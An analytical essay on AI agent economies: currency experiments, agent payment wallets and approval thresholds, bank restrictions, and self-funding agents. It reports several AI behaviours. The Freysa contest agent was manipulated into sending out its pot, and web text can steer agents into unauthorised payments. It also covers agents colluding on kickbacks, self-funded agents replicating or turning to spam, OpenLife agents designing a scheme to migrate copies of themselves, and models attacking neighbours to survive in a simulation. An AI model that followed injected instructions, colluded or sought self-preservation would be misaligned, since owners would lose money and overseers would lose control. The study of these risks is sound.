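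A holding cap would work only against deliberate hoarding, and only if the surplus went to someone who would spend it. In the town, moving money from rich agents to others would achieve little, because recipients spent only about 4 rupees of every 100 in a windfall. A cap would also take money from an agent that needed it for a purchase it had overlooked. Other anti-hoarding rules, such as expiry dates, would at least give that agent a reason to look for something to buy, if it noticed the rule. Pooling, which wal.sh includes in its exchange, gives agents larger things to buy.

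A cap on agents' balances also wouldn't affect the money in business accounts. A rule on wages would, but it wouldn't be enough to keep money circulating. With two tourists an hour, wages were 45 per cent of revenue. If businesses had to pay the same share in wages with six tourists an hour, wages would rise by about 334,000 rupees. If workers spent 4 per cent of that increase, only about 13,000 rupees would return to the businesses, or 1 per cent of revenue.

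### A market where agents have to buy

Money moves more readily where each agent needs something from the others. In a later version of *Diagon*, 25 agents received tasks from their owners each round and had to hire another agent to do each task. After computing costs, they produced 1.58 times as much value per completed task as agents that did their own tasks. Their wealth was more evenly spread, with a Gini coefficient of 0.33 instead of 0.42. Agents hired those that had hired them far more often than expected by chance.

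The simulation's rules caused much of this. Agents couldn't do their own tasks, and the rewards came from outside the market and were at least five times a typical computing cost. Even so, trade was profitable only when each contract covered a batch of similar work, because choosing a contractor and judging the result also used model time. An agent may therefore be right to do a small job itself.

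The hiring agent had to pay half the agreed price and decided whether to pay the rest after seeing the work. It underpaid for 14 per cent of adequate work. When agents learned which model family they were dealing with, trade between families dropped sharply, with no gain in quality. Credits could circulate quickly within each family but seldom reach the agent best suited to a job.

### From barter to a common currency

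The economist Alex Imas and the writer Rohit Krishnan studied an earlier step, whether agents need a currency to trade at all. They gave each agent one good and assigned it a different one to obtain. An agent could take one action per round and succeeded if it obtained the assigned good. Imas and Krishnan then changed how the agents could trade.

| Stage | What the agents had | Result |
|---|---|---|
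| Barter | Direct swaps | Worked in small groups; under 50% success by 8 to 12 agents |
| Hierarchy | A central planner | Slightly better |
| IOUs | Promises to repay | A few more trades, but no reliable growth |
| Money | An exchange with bids and offers | 100% success |

Barter fails because a swap needs two agents that each want what the other has. If wants are random in a group of eight, there is only a one-in-seven chance that the agent who owns what you want also wants what you have. Otherwise, you need a chain of trades. An IOU could replace the chain if a third agent accepted it as payment. The agents recognised in conversation that money was the sensible solution, but they never started using IOUs this way.

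The 100 per cent result in the last stage is weaker evidence for a common currency than it appears. That stage introduced money and a central exchange together, and prices stayed fixed in the eight-agent run. In no stage did agents carry money but still have to find each other, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the currency. Imas and Krishnan also note that the exchange worked without any of the friction a real one would have.

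The planner's poor result probably reflects how this planner worked rather than a limit on planning, since a planner that knows what each agent has and wants can match the goods to the agents. Krishnan's *Why Coase needs Hayek* compared three arrangements on 15 tasks. A lead model that divided the work among others scored 6.7 out of 10 and cost $5.33. A market in which models bid for tasks scored 7.2 and cost $1.34, while one strong model working alone also scored 7.2 and cost $1.69. The market did best on reasoning problems, where a second model could try after the first had failed. The single model did best on code, which needed one consistent design. A currency thus adds little when one agent can keep track of the whole task.

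Prices can also stop agents from sending one another too many requests. In *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, Imas and Krishnan simulated customers looking for service providers. When every customer had an agent, providers received five times as many requests, their response rate fell from 48 to 2 per cent, and the net benefit to participants fell by 88 per cent. Letting agents use money to signal how much they wanted a match recovered most of the loss.

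These experiments support a common currency for large groups of agents with different needs. They don't show whether agents would keep spending it, because in the barter test an agent was finished once it had the good it wanted. The co-op's recession began when people who already had a currency wanted to keep more of it in reserve.

Evidence from people suggests that a currency's supply and backing both affect trade. *Promise and Perils of Platform Money* (Wong, 2026) studied a barter community in Toronto that introduced its own redeemable tokens. A fivefold increase in the token supply raised the number of trades by about 57 per cent, and barter continued at the same level. When the platform restricted redemption and later stopped it, members became less willing to accept tokens, and trade in them fell.

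## From credits to real payments: agent wallets and human approval

Owners of AI agents pay for computing time in ordinary money, so, like the members of the Toronto barter community, they have reason to want a balance they can withdraw. But letting an agent send money out creates a risk that it will lose that money.

An operator can reverse a mistaken payment on an internal ledger. If an agent mistakenly pays a stranger $500 in real money, getting it back depends on how the agent paid. A cardholder can dispute some purchases through the card company, but a transfer on a public blockchain stays with the recipient unless the recipient sends it back. The operator can also freeze any account on an internal exchange, while real money can go to anyone.

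The possible loss also depends on where the money comes from. An agent with a prepaid wallet can spend only what the wallet holds, but an agent that uses its owner's credit card can spend up to the card's limit, which may be more than the owner has.

### Receiving money and spending it

An agent needs only an account number or a blockchain address to give customers in order to receive money, but it needs a password, a card or a cryptographic key to spend it. Existing payment systems therefore let an owner allow an agent to receive money without allowing it to spend any.

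Owners have good reason to let agents receive payments more freely than send them, because an incoming payment can't reduce the balance. An owner can refund a customer the agent overcharged, but has to persuade an overpaid supplier to return the money.

An agent that writes ten reports a day for $20 each earns $200 a day, but if customers pay straight into its owner's account, the agent can't buy anything. For the agent to spend autonomously, the owner must give it a way to pay and the authority to use it without asking. The owner can't tell much from the agent's good reports about how well it would spend the money. An agent that funds its own operation needs permission both to earn and to spend.

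Permission to receive payments still carries some risk. A stranger can overpay an agent with a stolen card and ask it to refund the difference, though this works only if the agent can also spend. A seller could also secretly pay a buying agent a rebate for choosing an overpriced product, which is possible only if the agent can receive payments.

According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Gain Wallet Access on Base*, the blockchain network Base added wallets in November 2026 that let agents receive, transfer and spend funds. The article also mentions Binance Wallet, which lets owners set spending limits and approve where transfers can go. A list of approved destinations is a strong safeguard because a deceived agent can't pay anyone who isn't on it.

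### How users grant authority to pay

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for some of its US subscribers on 13 November 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the first wallet that hides card details from agents and requires a security check for every purchase. Before each purchase, the user sees the item, the price and the card to be charged, and must confirm with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the card network then issues a substitute number with its own security code and expiry date. The real card is charged, but neither the agent nor the merchant sees its number.

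Walmart took a different approach in October with *Agent Profiles*, which it planned to launch within a month. When an agent shops with the customer's own login, nobody can tell from the order history which purchases were the agent's. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced a separate profile for each agent. According to Rijo's *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (2026), the customer can approve every purchase or let the agent buy within a limit (Walmart's examples are $50, $100 and $200). Walmart compares this to adding a cardholder to a credit card.

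Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules that different wallets and shops can adopt. The user signs a mandate, a digital record of what they asked for and approved, and the signature lets others check that nobody has altered it. A user who is present signs for a particular basket of goods. A user who will be away can sign conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent buys when an offer meets them.

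The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, is mainly for software that buys from other software. An agent requests data from a website, and the site replies with a price and the web's standard "Payment Required" code, 402. The agent's wallet signs a payment, the agent repeats the request with the payment attached, and the site sends the data. The agent doesn't need an account with the seller, and none of these steps requires a person.

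| System | Who sets the limit | What the user approves | How the user ends the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet | No standing budget at launch | Each purchase | By refusing the next purchase |
| Walmart Agent Profiles | The customer | Each purchase, or a spending limit | By turning off the agent's permissions |
| AP2 | The user, in the mandate | A basket, or conditions for a later purchase | By letting the mandate expire |
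| x402 | Whoever controls the wallet | Nothing within the protocol | By emptying the wallet or removing the agent's access |

Ending an agent's authority to spend stops only future payments. A customer who turns off a Walmart profile after a bad order still has to return the goods, and someone who buys data through x402 may have nothing to return.

The shop also has to accept the payment. Pogorelec points out that many retailers have tuned their defences to stop automated checkouts, so their fraud filters may reject an agent even when the customer has approved the purchase. OpenAI asks shops to recognise a method agents use to sign their requests.

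### A threshold without a total

Suppose an owner requires approval for payments of $50 or more, and the agent makes a hundred payments of $49. It spends $4,900 without the owner receiving an approval request. This can happen without any attempt to evade the rule, for example when the agent buys from a supplier that charges $49.

If the threshold is $h$ and the agent makes $n$ payments below it, the amount $U$ that it spends without approval satisfies

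$$U\le \min(nh,\;L)$$

where $L$ is the total limit for the same period. Without a total limit, $U$ grows with the number of payments. With a limit of $200 a day, four payments of $49 go through and the fifth does not. The agent then needs 25 days to spend the $4,900, which gives the owner time to notice.

Another rule adds up the payments since the last approval and requires a new approval when the next payment would bring the total to $50 or more. The second $49 payment then needs approval, and the agent can never spend more than $49 between approvals. But the owner has to answer 50 requests for the hundred payments.

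As Rijo notes, Walmart doesn't say in its announcement whether the customer's limit applies to each order, day or month. A $50 limit would allow at most $50 a month if it is monthly, and at most $1,500 in 30 days if it is daily. If it applies to each order, a hundred payments of $49 would all go through.

Even a well-defined limit at one shop doesn't cover the agent's purchases elsewhere. The card issuer can better enforce a total limit because it sees the charges from every shop. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*, reports that the payments processor FIS Global has called for virtual cards for agents, each with a spending limit, a list of permitted merchants and an automatic expiry date. An owner could give an agent a $200 card for one project without having to trust each shop's settings.

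### Requests that nobody reads

A lower threshold catches more payments but sends the owner more requests. The anonymous reference site sysdesign-wiki calls it "approval fatigue" when an agent's many small purchases overload the customer with notifications. The site also points out that when a family or company shares a card, it isn't clear who should approve a payment.

A request is worth sending only if reading it prevents more loss than the reader's time costs. Let $a$ be the cost of reading one request, $p$ the chance that the payment is wrong, and $c$ the chance that the reader notices. If a wrong payment loses its whole value, approval is worthwhile for payments larger than

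$$x^{*}=\frac{a}{pc}$$

Suppose a request takes 20 seconds to read and the reader's time is worth $30 an hour, so $a$, the cost of reading one request, is about 17 cents. If one payment in a hundred is wrong and the reader catches half of the wrong ones, approval is worthwhile for payments above about $33. If a tired reader catches only one in ten, that threshold rises to about $167. Extra requests can tire the reader and so make approval less useful for all the others.

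The formula assumes that wrong payments are accidental. A dishonest seller who knows the threshold can charge just below it, so the owner still needs a limit on total spending.

A face scan confirms that the right person approved a purchase, but that person may not have read the details. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* that each approval in ChatGPT Wallet creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. In a dispute, that record could count against a user who approved without reading.

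PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) cites its own research, in which consumers wanted an agent to ask permission before completing a purchase. That is easy to arrange for a few purchases a week. When an agent pays hundreds of times a day, a few requests about unusual payments, such as the first payment to a new recipient or one that the seller won't refund, probably protect the owner better than a request for every payment.

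### The banks' response

On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon told investors that the bank would not let just any outside agent into its systems. Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, reports that the bank refuses agents that try to log in with a customer's credentials but supports data sharing through authorised services. Within a week, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab had also said that outside agents could not move customers' money.

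An agent that logs in with a customer's password can do whatever the customer can do online, including transferring money to a stranger. An authorised connection lets the bank grant each permission separately. PYMNTS notes that the banks still let authorised connections read balances.

Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that a particular agent might try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). He described the total as small and thought few clients wanted to use agents this way. His figures can include only the attempts Schwab detected.

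Schwab lets approved language models connect, and some clients trade through them, but the models can't move money. A bad trade can still lose a lot, but the proceeds stay in the client's account, so someone who tricks the agent usually can't collect them.

Other firms combine trading, payments and human approval differently. The German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026. Hong reports that users had to approve trades, and the assistants couldn't make payments or withdraw money. The American broker Robinhood announced in May that customers could connect outside agents that trade shares and make credit card purchases without approval for each transaction.

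The banks also have commercial reasons to keep outside agents away. JPMorgan and Schwab are building their own automated tools. According to Cohen, Schwab's shares fell by more than 6 per cent in a single session because investors feared competition from Muse, an agent Meta launched in September. The risk may still be real, but these commercial interests are a reason to check how much harm has occurred.

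There is little public evidence so far that agents have caused harm in bank accounts, and the banks are acting mainly on what could happen. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts*, an opinion article, discusses an Axios report that agents in customers' accounts seemed to be doing more than the customers had asked. According to the article, there is "no confirmed epidemic" of agents emptying savings accounts.

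Some shops and airlines have also closed their sites to agents. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) contrasts Walmart with Amazon, which blocks agents from other companies. United Airlines said in November that it would stop agents from booking tickets. To address this, Meta and the customer service company Sierra are developing a proposed standard called Poppy, which would let an agent identify itself and show that it has the customer's permission. A bank could then tell an authorised agent from an intruder, but it would still have to decide what the authorised agent may do.

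### Error, deception, wrong goals and collusion

An agent can lose money by mistake, even when nobody is trying to cheat it. This happened to the agents that paid twice for the same financial data. It also happened to the two research agents that ran up a $47,000 bill by asking each other for clarification, although that bill was for model use, not wallet payments. A person who approves payments may catch a duplicate, but only if the request also shows the earlier payment. A limit on total spending caps the loss even if nobody notices the mistake.

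Outsiders have tricked agents into sending money from real wallets. In November 2024, the organisers of a public contest gave an agent called Freysa a pot of cryptocurrency and told it never to send the money to anyone. Contestants paid for each message they sent it. After 481 failed attempts, one contestant persuaded Freysa that its payment function was for receiving money, and it sent out the whole pot, worth about $47,000. The organisers meant someone to win eventually, but the result still shows that an instruction in a prompt is a weak way to protect a balance.

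AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrencies, lost about $106,000 in March 2025. An attacker got into its operators' control panel and queued messages that made the agent send the money. Because the attacker had the operators' access, a model that was harder to fool wouldn't have helped AIXBT, though it would have helped Freysa. A daily limit or a list of approved recipients could have reduced both losses, provided the attacker couldn't change the setting from the same panel.

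Attackers can also deceive agents at scale. Cross describes how malicious text on a web page can steer an agent into an unauthorised payment, which the agent might repeat many times before anyone notices. Criminals use agents of their own. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance research note about three open-source agents that allegedly worked together to break into at least 27 organisations. The agents took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of those organisations.

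An agent can also pursue the wrong goal. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), which draws on an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law, gives the example of an agent told to reduce transaction costs. The agent might route a payment through an intermediary that gets the agent's owner into trouble with regulators, even though it has made no error in the narrow sense and nobody has deceived it. A spending limit doesn't help much, because even a small payment can create a large legal problem.

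Collusion is harder to spot, since each payment can look normal. Suppose a buying agent could get an item for $40, but the seller's agent charges $48 and sends $4 back to the buying agent's wallet. The owner has overpaid by $8, which the two sides split, and the purchase is too small to trigger a $50 approval threshold. Agents in simulated worlds have traded favours for votes, so a deal like this is plausible, but neither of the wallet losses above involved collusion. An owner can make collusion less profitable by moving the agent's incoming payments into an account that the agent can't use.

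### Authority to spend and authority to judge

All these controls concern whether a payment may happen. Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge," and that this leaves out the harder question of whether the agent chose well.

In one example, an agent books a family holiday with a budget of $5,000. It buys nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and books a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that removes the checked bags. This isn't the holiday the family asked for, even though the user authorised the spending, the total is within budget, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

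AP2's signed mandates only partly solve this. A signature can prove what the user authorised, but not that the agent understood the user's preferences or acted in the user's interest. Wagman wants mandates to include the user's priorities, the trade-offs the user would accept, and when the agent must ask, such as before booking anything nonrefundable.

That condition would have caught the flights, and software could check it without understanding anything about holidays. A maximum distance from the beach would be almost as easy to check. But the user has to think of these conditions beforehand, and people often discover what they care about only when they see a bad option. A detailed mandate also takes time to write and read, so users may skim mandates the way they skim approval requests.

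Wagman also calls for a duty of loyalty. OpenAI isn't taking a share of purchases for now. If it or another platform later earns money from merchants, its agents could favour the ones that pay. Users couldn't easily tell, because an approval screen shows what the agent chose but not what it passed over. Regulators dealt with a similar conflict of interest among brokers and financial advisers through disclosure rules and obligations to act in the client's interest.

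### Who pays when the agent is wrong

An AI agent has no legal personhood under US law, so it can't own property, take on obligations or bear liability. As PYMNTS explains, responsibility for its payments has to fall on a user, a developer, a platform operator or some other legally recognised party. The balance in an agent's wallet therefore belongs to someone else, even if the software labels it as the agent's.

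Existing rules cover the simpler cases. ChatGPT Wallet keeps the card's usual protections, so a customer who receives a defective item can dispute the charge. According to Cross, card network rules assume a human buyer and, by default, make the merchant liable for disputed purchases by agents. That gives merchants a strong reason to block agents.

Cross also recalls a case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot had acted independently. A tribunal rejected the argument, so a company can't count on blaming its software. But Air Canada was trying to avoid responsibility for its own chatbot. In the holiday example, the user, the airline and the developer of the shopping agent are separate parties, and each can blame another.

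Wagman lists five parties that might bear the loss on the holiday: the user, who may have given an ambiguous instruction; the company behind the agent, which may have built a model that misread it; the airline, whose agent obtained terms that were worse for the user; a platform, which may have ranked the options badly; and a payment company, which carried out the transactions. No current rule determines which of them bears the loss.

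One approach is to assign the loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it introduced chip cards. Shops and banks that had not adopted chip technology had to bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave them a strong reason to upgrade.

In the wrong-weekend example, this principle gives different answers depending on the approval system. If the user approved the flights on a screen that clearly showed the dates, they could have prevented the loss in a few seconds. If the agent had standing authority to spend $5,000, the user saw nothing, and the company behind the agent could have prevented the loss more easily by making it confirm the dates. Requiring approval for every purchase therefore protects users from some mistakes but may also make them pay for the ones they miss.

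A company that expected to bear these losses would have a reason to make its agents ask for approval at the right moments. It could also buy insurance, because an insurer can price a risk once it knows who bears it. Wagman doubts that the industry will agree on such a rule by itself, since every company would rather someone else bear the loss.

Unclear liability has already affected access. In October, the Chinese news report *划清界限* (金融界, 2026) cited Wurster as saying that neither the bank nor the client controls an outside agent, and that nobody can say who is responsible if something goes wrong. Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers, according to PYMNTS.

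The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Hawley and Murphy introduced on 1 October 2026, would extend liability for computer crimes to operators and developers whose agents cause hacking damage. It might apply to a stolen balance, depending on how the thief got in, but it wouldn't settle who pays when an agent makes a poor purchase, such as booking a hotel too far from the beach.

### The case for payment without approval

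Wagman thinks approval for each purchase will not and should not last, because an agent that needs it is only "a faster checkout button". Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods. The payments company Stripe has similar plans, according to sysdesign-wiki.

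Speed is one reason to let agents pay without human approval. An agent trying to buy concert tickets may lose them while its owner is asleep, and an agent in the middle of a research task can't continue until someone approves the next source. These delays matter little when the agent buys one thing a week, but they can remove most of the benefit of using an agent when a task involves dozens of purchases from sellers that respond in under a second.

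The argument for letting agents pay without approval is strongest for very small payments. Suppose an agent spends $10 a day on 2,000 pieces of data at half a cent each. If its owner took five seconds to approve each payment, the approvals would take almost three hours a day. No sensible owner would do that, so the agent must either pay without approval or not make these purchases. A subscription would avoid the problem, but it would tie the agent to a few sellers.

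A fixed budget limits the risk. The owner could put $20 in a separate wallet for the day's data, with no automatic refill and no link to a credit card. If the agent pays twice, falls for a trick or colludes with a seller, the direct loss is at most $20. The owner approves one budget instead of 2,000 payments, and can check the day's total in the evening.

Capping an agent's budget works less well as the budget grows, because the most the agent can lose grows with it. The cap also limits only the amount spent, so an agent that buys something illegal for $5 can still cause serious trouble. And it doesn't prevent poor choices within the budget.

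Whether a purchase needs approval depends on its kind as well as its price. An owner who wants the same groceries every week can specify the shop, the items and a monthly spending limit, and can return most of what arrives by mistake. A family holiday costs more, is often nonrefundable and depends on preferences that are hard to write down, so it is worth the owner taking a few minutes to check the dates before the agent books.

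## Agents that must earn their own running costs: OpenLife and self-sovereign agents

An agent with $20 in its wallet and no automatic refill stops when the $20 is gone, even if its owner hasn't noticed a fault. But an agent that earns $20 a day and costs $15 a day to run keeps going, even if its owner forgets about it.

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call an agent self-sovereign if it can pay for its own operation and keep running without human involvement. They say no full example exists yet but think one could appear soon. The worry is that a self-funded agent continues unless someone steps in, whereas a sponsored agent stops when people stop paying for it. This would be a concern even if the agent weren't conscious and had no wishes of its own, because they assume it pursues a goal its developer chose, such as steady revenue.

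### The break-even condition

An agent funds itself when its expected revenue at least covers its running costs. In simplified symbols, Qu and colleagues' condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]\ge M+T+H+F+W$$

where $R$ is revenue over a chosen period, such as a week. The costs on the right are for running the language model ($M$), using outside tools ($T$), renting computers and storage ($H$), paying transaction fees ($F$), and repeating work that failed ($W$).

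Qu and colleagues cite a developer's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, but they don't give its costs. The agent earned about 10 cents a post, so it made a profit only if each post cost less than that to write and publish. They point out that the field lacks good tests that measure revenue and cost together, which makes any claim of self-funding hard to check.

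A more capable model may not help, because it can raise costs as well as revenue. In the simulated economy of Hansen and colleagues, the larger models spent more energy than they earned even when every model paid the same price per word fragment.

An agent with irregular income needs savings to cover its costs until money arrives, even if it breaks even on average. A worker on EpochX needs savings for the same reason when payment is delayed.

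### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues describe four levels between an ordinary agent and a self-sovereign one.

| Level | What the agent can do | What it takes to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with a sponsor's money and accounts | The sponsor ends the program or withdraws access |
| 2. Self-funding | Holds and spends money, and breaks even | The host shuts down the machine or account |
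| 3. Replicating | Also starts copies of itself on other machines | Defenders remove copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Self-modifying | Also changes its methods and code as conditions change | Several companies or authorities act together |

At level 2, the sponsor can no longer stop the agent by withholding money, but the host can still shut it down, however large its balance. At level 3, the host removes only one copy of the agent by shutting down a machine, so the move from level 2 to level 3 seems to matter most for safety.

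The levels build on one another because copies cost money. If one agent costs $15 a day, ten cost $150, and they may compete for the same customers. An agent that loses money each day would lose it faster if it copied itself.

Qu and colleagues also worry that a self-funded agent could turn to spam or phishing, even if its developer never intended it to. This could happen if the agent adjusts its methods to keep revenue steady and spam or phishing pays better than honest work. They expect safety training to make this less likely but not to rule it out. The risk is probably highest for an agent just short of breaking even, since a little more income would keep it running.

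### Keeping a hold on the money

A developer can keep some control over an agent by deciding who holds its earnings. If every copy of the agent has its own wallet and keeps all its income, the developer can't cut off funding to any of them. A shared wallet that the developer can empty restores the power a sponsor has to stop paying, but it also lets one faulty copy spend the money that all the others need.

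Qu and colleagues describe a compromise in which each copy has a private wallet and pays a levy on its surplus. When the private balance exceeds a threshold, the agent sends a fraction of the excess to a wallet shared with the developer. If the agent pays the levy once a day, its balance just before the payment levels off at

$$B^{*}=\theta+\frac{s}{\tau}$$

where $\theta$ is the threshold, $s$ the agent's daily profit and $\tau$ the fraction it hands over. With a threshold of $300, a profit of $10 a day and a levy of one half, the balance levels off at $320. The agent then pays $10 and keeps $310. From that point the developer receives the whole daily profit.

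An agent with $310 that costs $15 a day could run for about 20 days after its income stopped. With a threshold of $30, it would last less than three days. The levy therefore works like a holding cap, and a low cap clearly improves safety here because it limits how long an agent can keep running once someone cuts off its income. The cap doesn't stop an agent that is still earning.

These figures assume the levy applies to the whole excess every day. If it applied only once to each new dollar of profit, the agent would keep half its profit and its savings would grow indefinitely. Qu and colleagues don't specify which they mean.

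Someone must also enforce the levy. If the agent's own code makes the transfer, an agent that can rewrite its code can stop paying. A wallet service outside the agent's control would have to collect the money, as some services already enforce spending limits.

Qu and colleagues expect shared wallets and levies to appear before fully independent wallets, because developers can profit from shared wallets and levies. That profit also makes them weaker safeguards, since a developer who receives $10 a day from an agent has a reason to leave it running even when it harms other people.

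### Six agents on the open internet

Researchers in artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce features of living things in software, tested whether agents could cover their own running costs. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the real internet for about twelve weeks, from late March to mid-June 2026. Two agents used Claude models, two used Gemini, one used GPT, and one used a smaller model on local hardware.

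The researchers gave the agents no tasks. The agents had long-term memory, could post publicly and use online services, and could rewrite the files that described who they were and how they should act. Every model call reduced an agent's budget, and an agent that ran out would stop.

Each agent started with $600. None earned enough to continue once that was gone, so on 9 May the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day. Masumori and colleagues think the agents fell short both because they weren't yet good at sustained work of their own choosing and because the internet gave them almost no way to earn.

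Some of the money was wasted on waking agents that had nothing to do. The software woke them at regular intervals, at first every five minutes. Overnight, an agent would wake dozens of times, at a few cents each, and go back to sleep, which used up most of the daily budget. At 5 cents per wake-up, a full day at this rate would cost $14.40, nearly all of the later allowance. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let agents set it themselves.

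The agents then had trouble selling anything. Their mass posting drew little response, and someone once dismissed it as "slop". Platforms blocked their attempts to make money, and the agents often failed authentication checks. They turned to writing that only they could produce and to building relationships with readers.

The first agent, sami, collected its essays into a short book and published it around day 79. On day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5, the first money any of the agents had earned outside a task the researchers had set. That would pay for eight hours of sami's daily allowance, so sami would need to sell three copies a day to cover the allowance from book sales alone.

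The agents produced plenty of work but lacked customers. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music, another made animations, and sami wrote a blog and a small game.

### The instruction that the researchers removed

OpenLife runs on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. OpenClaw's standard instructions include a passage stating that the agent has no goals of its own and must not pursue self-preservation, replication, resources or power. In late April the researchers deleted this passage and removed the agents' habit of staying silent when idle. They told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world" and changed the labels in the agents' transcripts from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other".

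The number of spontaneous messages then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, so a slow reply could count. They think the new instructions plausibly caused much of the rise, but they had made several changes and had no comparison group.

They report that they have seen no harmful escalation, capture of resources or attempt to bypass containment. This is mildly reassuring. By mid-June the six agents had run without the deleted instruction for about seven weeks, or 42 agent-weeks in total. Even if each agent-week were an independent test, seeing no incidents in that time would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate as high as about one incident every 14 agent-weeks.

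The most relevant period, when the agents were free of the instruction and in real danger of running out of money, lasted only about two weeks. The allowance then began, and the agents no longer had to earn money to keep running.

In the clearest safety failure, an agent called liv received an unsolicited email containing an API key, a code that gives a program access to an online service. It ran a command with the key before checking who had sent it. Masumori and colleagues say this did no serious damage. But an agent short of money has a reason to accept free access to services, and attackers could exploit that. After the incident, the agents began to record how far they trusted each contact and warned one another about a fraudulent job marketplace.

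The agents also designed a scheme to help one another survive. Once the other agents agreed that an agent's host had failed, an encrypted copy of that agent could move to another machine. Masumori and colleagues present this as mutual aid. It is also a step towards the third of Qu and colleagues' levels, and it would be much more worrying in agents that nobody was watching.

### How much OpenLife can tell us

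Masumori and colleagues call OpenLife a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment. People opened accounts for the agents, repaired failures and made changes the agents asked for. A seventh agent changed the code under human supervision. The researchers kept adding tools during the run, so an agent in June was quite different from the same agent in April.

The agents also knew something about the experiment. The researchers didn't describe it in the prompts, but they didn't hide it either, and the new instructions called the agents artificial life. When an agent wrote about survival, it may have been repeating ideas it had read about itself.

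These problems weaken the findings about behaviour much more than the finding about money. Human help, new tools and a subsidy should have made it easier to earn, yet the agents still made almost nothing. But the result may not apply to an agent whose developer wants a profit, because nobody told the OpenLife agents to find the most lucrative work, and after 9 May they had little need to.

Masumori and colleagues conclude from the run that a language model can be competent at solving problems it is given but much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep it running. Their own conduct also suggests that a sponsor's power to stop paying protects people only if the sponsor is willing to use it. They could have let the agents run out of money but chose to pay instead, and the paper's acknowledgements thank all seven agents by name.

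### An earlier test of scarcity

The OpenLife team had reason to expect that a shortage would affect the agents. Two of its members, Masumori and Ikegami, had put language-model agents in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a classic computer model in which simple creatures compete for food (*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, 2025). The agents had a supply of energy and lived on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and a food source supplied 50. Agents could share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt included the rule that an agent with no energy dies, but no instruction to survive.

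In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. Some trials added a sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, an agent was told to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned that stepping on the poison would soon kill it.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Followed the treasure instruction despite poison |
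|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |

The sharing column covers trials without the game sentence. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models followed the treasure instruction every time, and GPT-4o-mini followed it half the time.

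Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models absorbed habits of survival from human writing. They read the drop in GPT-4o's attacks under the game sentence as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a real survival instinct. But the study appears to have run only six trials per model, since every percentage is a multiple of one sixth and the published averages also fit that number. On that count, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and one of six with it. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8 times in 100.

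The agents also had few choices. With no food, killing the neighbour was the only listed action that could raise an agent's energy, and it would only postpone the agent's own death. Five of the eight models never attacked, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the paper's claim that larger models are more aggressive doesn't fit its own table very well.

The treasure test is hard to interpret too. The three models that always obeyed moved an average of only 6.7 squares north, about half as far as on the safe path, perhaps because the poison killed them on the way. An agent that refused to enter the poisoned area may have done so because it judged that it couldn't complete the task, not because it put its own survival first.

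Later work has extended the study without repeating it directly. *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, by Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues, used GPT-4o-mini in a version where agents fought and the one with more sugar usually won. The model attacked in this version, though it never had in the two-agent test. It attacked more often when it had more sugar than its neighbour, although it couldn't see the neighbour's supply. The researchers also told agents that genetic difference increases aggression, but this explained less than 0.1 per cent of the variation in attacks.

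Hansen and colleagues found less hostility. In one version they halved the number of available jobs, and in another they gave agents a cheap way to sabotage one another. The agents seldom used it, though under the individual goal some gave others self-serving advice about what to do next. The study used small models, with at most nine billion parameters.

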